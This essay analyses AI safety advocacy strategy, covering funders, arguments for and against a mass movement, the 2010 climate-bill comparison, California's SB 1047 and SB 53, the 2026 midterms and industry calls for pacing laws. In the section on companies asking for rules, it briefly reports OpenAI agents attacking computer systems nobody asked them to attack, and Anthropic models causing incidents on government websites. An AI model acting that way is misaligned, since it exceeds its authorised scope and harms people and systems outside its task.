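There seems to be no complete breakdown of spending by purpose, but the following sums give a rough idea. They include funding for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring leading scientists together (Packard Foundation, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* grant record), and for the family project (Future of Life Institute, *Institute for Family Studies*, 2026).

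| Purpose | Funding | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Research on making AI systems do what people intend | Coefficient to Resolution | $160 million |
| Research on controlling AI systems that resist safeguards | Coefficient to Redwood Research, over two years | More than $70 million |
| Data on AI progress | Coefficient to Epoch AI, over three years | $68 million |
| Expert dialogue | Packard to the International Dialogues, 2025–2026 | $450,000 |
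| Political campaigns | Anthropic to Public First Action | $20 million |
| Protests and volunteer chapters | PauseAI's total funds since 2023, excluding PauseAI US | Under $600,000 |
| Family groups | Future of Life Institute to the Institute for Family Studies | $550,000 |
| Labour, arts, education, democracy and security | Humanity AI, over five years | More than $500 million |

The three research grants total about $300 million, more than six times HCAN's whole budget for the health reform campaign. Some of that research may be worth more than any law, but the known funding for organising people around catastrophic risk is tiny by comparison.

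### Leicht's case against a movement

In September 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, urged funders to keep their distance from attempts to build a popular movement. He argues first that technical demands quickly become outdated. A movement might have formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or rules for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. By 2025, Leicht writes, such demands would have been basically unworkable. Experts can drop an outdated proposal, but people who joined a movement because of it may feel betrayed when it is dropped.

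Climate campaigners had less of this problem, because a cap on emissions meant roughly the same thing in 2010 as in 2003. PauseAI responds that a movement needs one clear demand and can leave the drafting to specialists. HCAN shows this is possible, since its members signed a set of principles and kept campaigning after they lost the public option. But 1Sky turned against the climate bill when its terms changed. A group that exists to demand a pause could easily do the same if Congress offered mandatory testing instead.

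Leicht also points out that a movement would have no visible sign of progress. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to speed limits without losing their purpose. Nobody can observe a small fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories may do harm, for example if a company stops releasing its best models but keeps using them internally. This objection is hard to answer. A movement can count the laws it helps to pass, but its members still wouldn't know whether those laws work.

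He also worries about capture. Complicated arguments about losing control of AI will persuade few people to join, so organisers will have to appeal to fears about jobs, inequality or the environment. Legislators can then satisfy the public's wish for "AI regulation" with a law that does little to prevent catastrophe. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to one of his later essays, offers a counterexample. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to halt the construction of data centres, a popular cause on the left, would also ban exports of advanced chips to countries without laws against existential risks from AI. So a populist bill can include a provision on existential risk, although that provision might be among the first dropped in negotiations.

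**Manufactured support.** Leicht thinks the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws in 2025 because the public opposition to it looked genuine. If safety funders had organised the calls, the ban's supporters could have dismissed them. He says officials in the Trump administration already watch where safety money goes. According to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, the opposition also had little to do with existential risk, so the ban's defeat is a warning about broad alliances as well as a success for them.

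The objection is stronger against new groups than against established ones. HCAN worked through established groups, and one congresswoman's staff asked it for more calls even though they knew where the calls came from. Legislators don't necessarily ignore organised support, though they may well ignore a month-old group with a single donor.

Leicht expects the public to judge the whole field by its most extreme members, because few people know it well. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The man arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack.

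Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues the opposite, that organising gives angry people something better to do. It notes that decades of climate activism did not lead to the violence against oil executives that one might have expected. That is reassuring but doesn't prove much about AI activism. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, says radical groups can help or hurt moderate ones. The road-blocking campaign Insulate Britain was unpopular, but her organisation says it drew much more attention to home insulation. Leicht replies that moderates benefit only if the public can tell them apart from the radicals, which is harder when the same donors fund both.

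### What Leicht would fund instead

Leicht recommends supplementing experts with narrow groups that each speak for one constituency on one issue. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that made progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse material. Unions and artists could have similar groups. Each would have real members and its own reason to care about AI, and a mistake by one would do less damage to the others.

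This is closer to Skocpol's approach than the title of his essay suggests, because it brings in people outside Washington through interests they already have. But Skocpol wanted the groups to agree on a goal, as HCAN's members had. Without one, a musicians' group might stop campaigning once it won a copyright law.

In July 2026, with the staff money on its way, Leicht returned to the subject in *The Flood*. He complains that only a handful of advocacy groups are ready to take the money, and that ties to allies limit what those groups can accept. Most child-safety groups, unions and populists would never trade away state AI laws for a federal law on catastrophic risk. Leicht admits he had liked a draft along those lines, and a leading safety group ran advertisements against one of the draft's sponsors.

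Leicht would spread the money over many organisations, including conservative ones, partly because a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate. Some donors would prefer to put everything behind one strategy, but he argues that once a group has found a good message and a few political champions, more money for it achieves little and attracts opponents. The climate campaign supports part of his argument, since USCAP had plenty of money and expertise but hardly anyone who could speak to Republican primary voters.

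Leicht also welcomes the prospect that his new groups would sometimes fight each other. This is riskier than he suggests, because when a bill needs every vote it can get, one safety group's objection could give a hesitant senator an excuse to vote no.

### The case for breadth

Supporters of a broad coalition argue from legislators' incentives. PauseAI cites a member of the European Parliament who agreed with its position at a conference in Brussels in February 2026 but asked for more public support. Experts can convince a legislator that a risk is real, but someone still has to make it worthwhile for the legislator to act. Skocpol made nearly the same argument about the climate campaign.

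Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that the safety cause will never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". McCoy expects Congress to act on AI in some form, and thinks whoever is organised by then will influence the result. John Sherman of the AI Risk Network also wants advocates to approach people who worry about their children or a nearby data centre. Both work for groups that would benefit if donors agreed with them.

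The insiders' record also gives some reason to look for broader support. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act both included measures that safety advocates wanted. But Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that Trump withdrew the order and that the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. An insider strategy can also become partisan. A commenter on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, an essay in favor of moving money out of research, blames the insiders for some of the hostility, saying that they offered technical proposals to the people in power, who were Democrats, and that Republicans then opposed what had been a fairly neutral subject. Another commenter doubted that this opposition would last, and pointed to Republican interest in protecting AI whistleblowers.

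Polls show widespread concern about AI. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Federal policy still went the other way, according to the post. Skocpol's account would predict this outcome.

Few people are organised around extinction risk so far. A San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and PauseAI's largest protest, in London, drew about 300. By comparison, the Tea Party had about 900 local groups that met regularly.

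The public worries more about other AI risks than about extinction. *Notes from the other existential risk* reports that when Anthropic asked the public about AI, 64 percent named job loss and 27 percent named rogue AI, which came last. Extinction also ranked last in every demographic group in a 2025 poll cited by Transformer, which concludes that the safety cause has to join a coalition to be heard at all. Leicht could use the same figures to argue that the safety cause would be the weakest member of that coalition.

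Much depends on whether the allies can agree on a demand that would reduce catastrophic risk. Rogers thinks the climate movement held together because everyone in it wanted less warming, and she isn't sure that AI's critics could find a similar shared goal. Screenwriters, parents and residents near a data centre may distrust AI companies, but copyright payments, age checks and limits on water use would do little to stop a company from losing control of its systems. Outside testing or stronger legal liability might interest several of these groups. Donors should probably find out whether the groups would support such a demand before funding the coalition.

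### The climate comparison, mostly without 2010

Many AI writers have looked to the climate movement for lessons. In 2023 the scientist Erik Hoel advised AI safety advocates to copy climate activists' "panic, lobbying, and outrage". Another 2023 essay, *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, instead recommends hopeful messages and a broad coalition. It credits the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 to organisations that had spent years designing policies and getting to know politicians. Congress scaled back the law in 2025, which weakens the example.

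Waging Nonviolence (2025) points out that the climate movement took decades of grassroots work to build. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work in environmental policy, sees in the movement a warning against trusting industry and against becoming one party's cause. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* draws on the history for advice on regulation.

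*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, argues that AI safety has plenty of policy ideas but still lacks a broad movement. It argues that crises alone don't produce laws, because attention moves on unless somebody keeps up the pressure. According to the essay, AI may be easier to regulate than greenhouse gases, because only a few companies build the most advanced AI while billions of people produce emissions. But it is harder to argue for restraint with AI, because people claim it could cure cancer and nobody claimed that about fossil fuels.

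None of these writers appears to cite Skocpol or USCAP, and it is hard to find anyone writing about AI who does. They mostly compare AI safety with the whole climate movement over several decades. That comparison favours movement-building almost by definition, because the climate movement grew from a few worried scientists to millions of supporters. The fight of 2009 and 2010 is closer to the decision donors now face, because it involved particular funders and a particular bill that needed 60 votes in the Senate. It is also less encouraging for both sides, since the insiders lost and the best-known grassroots coalition opposed the final bill.

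USCAP's corporate members left when it suited them, which supports De Simone's warning about industry. But BP, one of those members, later helped defend Washington State's carbon cap after getting concessions. AI safety donors could learn more from why BP changed its position than from a general rule about whether to trust companies.

### What the dispute turns on

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice depends on a few guesses. Suppose a narrow coalition has a 10 percent chance of passing a strong law worth 100 points, for an expected value of 10. A broad coalition has a 30 percent chance, but its allies' demands weaken the law to 50 points, for an expected value of 15. Now suppose the broad coalition also has a 20 percent risk of causing a backlash that does 40 points of harm, whether or not the law passes. That lowers its expected value by 8 points to 7, so the narrow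 coalition is better.

Small changes can reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Narrow coalition | Broad coalition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 |
| The broad coalition's backlash risk is 10 percent | 10 | 11 |
| The diluted law is worth only 20 points | 10 | –2 |
| The narrow coalition's chance is only 3 percent | 3 | 7 |
| The narrow coalition has a 10 percent risk of the same backlash | 6 | 7 |

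With the other numbers unchanged, the two are equal when the broad coalition's backlash risk is 12.5 percent. Nobody can estimate such a risk precisely enough to know whether it is above or below that figure.

Leicht's fear of capture corresponds to the third row, where allies leave so little in the law that the campaign does more harm than good. McCoy's argument corresponds to the fourth, where experts without allies have almost no chance. The climate campaign is most relevant to the last row. USCAP's insider plan met a furious backlash, though advocates on both sides tend to discuss backlash as a danger of mass movements.

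The example doesn't account for time. PauseAI hopes to reach critical mass in two to three years, which would be very fast, and some donors expect dangerous systems within about the same period. Chapters that might be ready in 2032 would be of little use to those donors. Unions, churches and parents' organisations already have members, as HCAN's local groups did, and could be ready much sooner, if they want a law that catastrophic-risk donors also think is worth passing.

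## What recent AI policy fights show about the comparison

Between 2024 and 2026, AI safety groups fought over two California bills, a federal ban on state AI laws and a congressional election. In late 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies asked for regulation. These fights involve the groups that donors would be funding, so they are in some ways a better guide than the events of 2010. But none has produced a federal law yet.

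### The ban on state AI laws

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into their tax bill, which also cut back the clean energy credits. The Senate version tied the ban to federal broadband money so that the ban would qualify for reconciliation. Supporters wanted to avoid rules that differed from place to place. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*.

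The opposition included Republican governors, attorneys general of both parties, unions, child-safety groups, musicians and right-wing populists. Leicht calls the alliance "almost impossibly broad". AI safety groups belonged to it but did not lead it, and most of the other members had little interest in extinction risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also publicly opposed the ban. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports his argument that ten years was far too long given how fast AI was moving.

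On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, its opponents did much better than the clean energy companies, which had far more money at stake in the same bill. One reason is that cutting the energy credits helped pay for the tax cuts, while Republicans could drop the ban at almost no cost to the budget.

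The winning alliance looks more like the opponents of the 2010 climate bill than its supporters. Oil companies, Tea Party groups and 1Sky all opposed that bill without agreeing on anything else. An alliance doesn't need a common plan to block something, so the 99–1 vote is weak evidence that the same groups could pass a law.

Later attempts at pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, went as follows:

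- In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* notes that it challenged voters in Republican and Democratic states alike, from South Dakota to California. An order can't repeal a state's law, though.
- In March 2026 the White House published a national policy framework that focused on pre-emption.
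- In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Trahan wrote that Mythos, an Anthropic model with alarming hacking abilities, had persuaded her to join.

The nearly 300-page draft would have turned the most ambitious state rules for advanced AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and given more money to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In return, many state laws on AI development would have lapsed.

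Prominent safety groups rejected the draft bill. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that, by Leicht's account, left out the draft's safety rules and linked pre-emption to murders and school shootings. Leicht admits that the bill was probably never going to pass. He worries more that other legislators will see how the groups treated Trahan and decide not to propose compromises.

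State AI laws are now what the EPA's authority was in 2010, an existing protection that advocates would have to give up to get a federal law. The safety groups refused that trade, as 1Sky had, because they expected a better offer later. By the end of 2026 that looked like a reasonable bet, since Congress had passed no pre-emption law and Democrats had won both chambers. But waiting can go badly wrong, as it did for climate campaigners, who waited 12 years after 2010 for their next major federal law and got one without an emissions cap.

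### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener needed two attempts to get an AI safety law enacted in California, even though Democrats controlled both chambers of the legislature and the governorship. Party division was therefore not the main obstacle.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties of large developers | Write a safety plan, hire outside auditors every year, be able to shut a model down | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers |
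| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security California Action | Secure AI Project, Encode, Economic Security California Action |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave qualified support | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI and Meta | Opposed | Opposed |
| Governor Gavin Newsom | Vetoed | Signed |

The coalition for SB 1047 was already fairly broad. Its supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk. Google and several well-known California Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models regardless of what people used them for. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53.

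The bill's content changed most between the two attempts. The sponsors gave up compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement, and in return they got a bill that a cautious governor could sign and one leading company would endorse. That is close to an insider strategy, because it relied on an expert report and a bargain. A larger public campaign might have helped, but the sponsors didn't need one to change Newsom's mind.

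The drawback was a weaker law, but it doesn't seem to have ended demand for a stronger one. New York passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, which Transformer reported Governor Kathy Hochul tried to turn into another SB 53. By late 2026 Amodei was asking Congress for outside audits, one of the provisions Wiener had dropped. The speed of AI progress may explain this more than SB 53 does, but in this case, at least, a modest first law did not prevent further demands.

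The California sponsors also had an advantage over USCAP, because Wiener could introduce a new bill to much the same legislature a few months after the veto. After the federal climate bill failed in 2010, its supporters lost the House that November.

Neither California fight involved election spending on the scale that came later, but the industry's donors remembered both. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* described Wiener as "despised" by many of the people behind Leading the Future, the industry's new election fund. In November 2026 he won the House seat Pelosi was giving up.

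### The 2026 midterms

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025, a month after the Senate removed the ban on state laws. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. A rival network, Public First, followed a few months later to support candidates who favour stronger safety rules.

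Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, also distinguishes a group of populist committees that attack politicians close to the industry.

| Network | Main backers | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Lost all three competitive races, won mostly in safe seats |
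| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to its non-profit arm), Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Its Democrats won, its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI industry employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All 11 targets lost |

(Anthropic stipulated that its gifts could not go to elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the network.)

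By Gage's count, the industry side spent $27.9 million on federal races, and the safety and populist committees together spent $44.4 million. This reverses the pattern of 2010, when opponents of the climate bill outspent environmental groups on elections by about ten to one. A different tracker puts the total for AI super PACs slightly higher, at $79 million across 68 seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Either part of the $100 million was only pledged, or much of it went to things these records don't cover.

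The largest fight was the June primary for a Democratic seat in Manhattan. Public First spent about $15 million to help Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to stop him. Bores finished second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had been the favourite from the start and had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network got much for its money. Sledge finds that this race accounted for $21.3 million, or 42 percent, of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries.

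The race is Leicht's main evidence against concentrated spending, which he thinks opponents can cancel out at a fraction of the cost. Such spending also makes other candidates afraid to discuss AI, because they don't want their own races to attract the same money. The New York figures fit his argument, though Lasher led early, so Bores might have lost even if the industry had spent nothing.

Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than on any other candidate in the November elections. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, calls this the only competitive race the network entered. Gage also counts two House races, both of which the network lost.

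Hashim also writes that safety committees "won big", which is too generous. Gage names nine Public First candidates in the general election. All four Democrats won, and four of the five Republicans lost. Eight of the nine results could have been predicted from party alone, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The populists' 11 victories were also largely predictable from party. Both committees count Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so there were ten targets, nine of them Republicans.

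Super PACs can make their records look better than they are by backing likely winners. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's network advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Donors who receive a report from an AI network next year should ask for its record in competitive races.

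The safety and populist committees' $44.4 million nearly matched HCAN's whole budget for health reform. Unlike the environmental charities of 2010, the committees could use their money to threaten politicians' seats. But most election spending pays for advertising, which doesn't build a local membership that can press the winners when a bill comes up.

The most lopsided results came from campaigns that had little to do with either network. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. Residents cared about electricity bills, water and noise, and they could vote on an issue that affected their own area. These campaigns look more like Skocpol's idea of organising than anything the AI safety groups have built, though nobody knows how many of the local groups will last.

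### The companies ask for rules

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government for tools to slow AI down if necessary (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Their employers took up the idea in September.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing AI development because AI systems were increasingly building their own successors and a group of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that no one had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every leading company, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, then seeking an agreement with countries such as China.

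*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026) reports that other executives backed him within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the companies needed to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but left the details open. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

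At the end of November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test the models and audit the companies.
3. Independent evaluators must work inside the companies.
4. A company must wait before it uses a new model to develop the next one, perhaps 60 to 90 days.
5. The government must be able to control the pace, which could include blocking training or a release.

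He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman published a memo the same day supporting shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. But 11 weeks after the September essay, Congress had passed nothing.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He reasons that large companies can easily absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. A $20 million compliance bill would be 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 20 percent for one that earns $100 million.

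This objection is weaker when the law exempts small developers, as California's does, because most of the costs then fall on the companies that asked for the rules. But an exemption is risky, since safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. Sacks is also no more neutral than Amodei, because he runs a venture capital firm.

In September Sacks dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. This is a fair test of their sincerity, though a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. Anthropic has since slowed down a little, delaying training of its next model by six weeks and promising to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls that wait hopelessly inadequate, and it is far shorter than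 the one Amodei wants Congress to impose.

Safety researchers were friendlier than Sacks but not satisfied. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) sees a step in the right direction but wants a pause as soon as possible and a deal with China. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative National Review, Terry (2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

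### The same companies on both sides

USCAP's corporate members could help write a climate bill while their trade associations fought it. The nearest equivalent in AI is OpenAI. Brockman signed the November memo for shared limits, and he is also one of the largest donors to Leading the Future. The network says it wants a national law, so the two positions don't flatly contradict each other. But a company in this position does well whether Congress passes a mild federal law or nothing at all. Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working, so the arrangement may not last.

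Anthropic's political spending has mostly matched its public statements, but its position on pre-empting state laws has not been entirely consistent. In June 2026 it wanted state laws to stand unless Congress passed something at least as strict, according to Quartz (2026). In October it circulated a draft bill that included pre-emption. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that a senior Anthropic policy official took back parts of the draft after a backlash. In a November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

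This lost the company some trust. Trump administration officials were already annoyed that Amodei had attended a meeting with the president in September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had caused incidents on government websites. Anthropic says it told the agencies once it had finished its reviews. A safety group that relies on one company for access to Washington would share the embarrassment of incidents like these.

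Fear of stricter rules drew companies into USCAP, and it may also explain why AI companies are asking for limits. Berkowitz suggests that asking may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed making the most advanced AI illegal. If fear is the motive, the companies' support should weaken when the threat does. Donors who want an agreement with the industry therefore have some reason to fund groups pressing for the stricter rules it fears.

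The safety groups are in a better position than EDF and the NRDC were, because they haven't signed a joint plan they have to defend. Lifland can welcome Amodei's plan and still campaign for a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on state laws but considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

### The parties are less divided, for now

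Skocpol's strongest evidence about the 2010 failure was that Republicans had stopped voting for environmental laws years before. There is no comparable voting record for AI, because Congress has never held a decisive vote on safety rules for advanced models. The Senate's 99–1 vote was to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

Dislike of AI crosses party lines among voters. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a poll in which 26 percent of voters had positive feelings about AI and 46 percent had negative ones. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen 2026) describes a backlash that has put the socialist senator and Trump's former strategist on the same side, whereas carbon pricing never had a supporter like Bannon.

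Politicians are dividing over AI faster than voters are. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that companies, not Congress, were responsible for AI safety (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Trump opposed a slowdown, while Barack Obama and Kamala Harris called for public oversight (Open Magazine, *AI’s Brake War*, 2026). Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, told Curi that his party should "go on offense" against the industry's money and data centres. That might win elections, but Republicans could come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, as they did climate policy. The defeat of Public First's Republicans also leaves fewer people in the party to argue otherwise.

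Votes will be somewhat easier to find in the next Congress than in 2010. The morning after the election, Hashim expected Democrats to hold perhaps 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster. Trahan, now in the majority, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that the party can't wait until 2028.

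But the president is hostile this time, or at least unpredictable. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any strict bill has to survive a veto. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, which on Hashim's numbers means 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat votes yes. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, doubt that Democrats will stay united. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill after such a heavy defeat. If Hashim is wrong, the Senate numbers are about as bad as they were for the carbon cap.

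### Little for voters to see, but little to pay

Voters could not see the benefit of a law that prevented an AI catastrophe. Irwin and colleagues argue that Democrats' AI policies must affect people's daily lives if the party wants to keep their support in 2028, and safety testing does not meet that standard at all. Even a carbon cap would do better, because it could pay voters a dividend.

The lack of a direct household cost matters more, though. Opponents of cap and trade could tell a family that it would pay thousands of dollars a year. Requiring Anthropic to let auditors into its offices wouldn't raise anyone's petrol or heating bills, so opponents have to talk about China or lost growth instead. Those are serious arguments, but they are harder to express as a cost to each household.

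AI's visible costs currently help supporters of regulation rather than its opponents. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* notes that Abigail Spanberger won the Virginia governorship in 2025 after campaigning for data centres to "pay their fair share" for electricity. A bill that combined such a charge with safety testing would give voters a reason to care about it. The testing rules would still need their own defenders, since people who like their lower electricity bills may not know or mind if Congress later drops the tests.

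How much AI has mattered at the polls so far is unclear. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victory partly to anxiety about AI, while Hashim thinks it decided few votes outside local contests. Hashim's view seems more plausible, because people readily call a topic important when a pollster names it. A party that wins in Kansas and South Carolina is also probably benefiting from something larger than anxiety about AI.

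### Donors have months, not years

USCAP took two years to agree on its Blueprint, and HCAN worked for about as long before the health law passed. Hashim expects Congress to pass an AI bill in the first few months of 2027. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht likewise advised preparing for the period just after the midterms, before the presidential primaries make compromise harder. If Amodei's estimate is right, a seriously dangerous system could exist between March and September 2027.

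Congress may settle the main terms before Anthropic's employees can donate most of their shares. Leicht suggests that future donors announce now what they would fund, so that groups can hire in advance, and that established foundations pay the early costs. Coefficient Giving and a few others could cover those costs.

A short deadline favours organisations that already exist, such as unions and churches. But if the first bill fails or is weak, donors will be glad to have local groups, which take three years to build. Climate funders regretted after 2010 that they had started none. Donors who expect danger soon can therefore reasonably spend some money on slower work, unless they are confident that nothing they do after 2027 will matter.

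### What the allies' demands would do

The evidence on whether a broad coalition's demands reduce catastrophic risk is mixed, and it depends on the demand.

The defence of state laws probably helped protect SB 53, the country's first law on catastrophic AI risk. Newsom signed it less than three months after the Senate removed the proposed ban on state laws, which might have made SB 53 useless or cost California federal money. Most of the people who called their senators were thinking about children, artists or local control rather than catastrophic risk. A year later, much of the same alliance helped defeat a draft that would have applied similar rules nationwide. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the next Congress offers.

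Opposition to data centres is harder to judge. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American capacity. Less computing power could slow the development of dangerous models, as Lifland and others want. But companies can build elsewhere, and they would probably give up consumer products before research.

Legal liability may be the most useful common demand. Parents, artists and workers all want to be able to sue AI companies, and the threat of enormous damages gives companies a reason to prevent disasters. Amodei accepts part of this. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that obeying an AI law should not protect companies from lawsuits, but that they should pay only when they have failed to take reasonable care. Hashim thinks Congress might consider strict liability, under which a company pays for the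 harm it causes even if it was careful. The companies have not offered that, and a coalition that demanded it would soon find out how much regulation they would accept.
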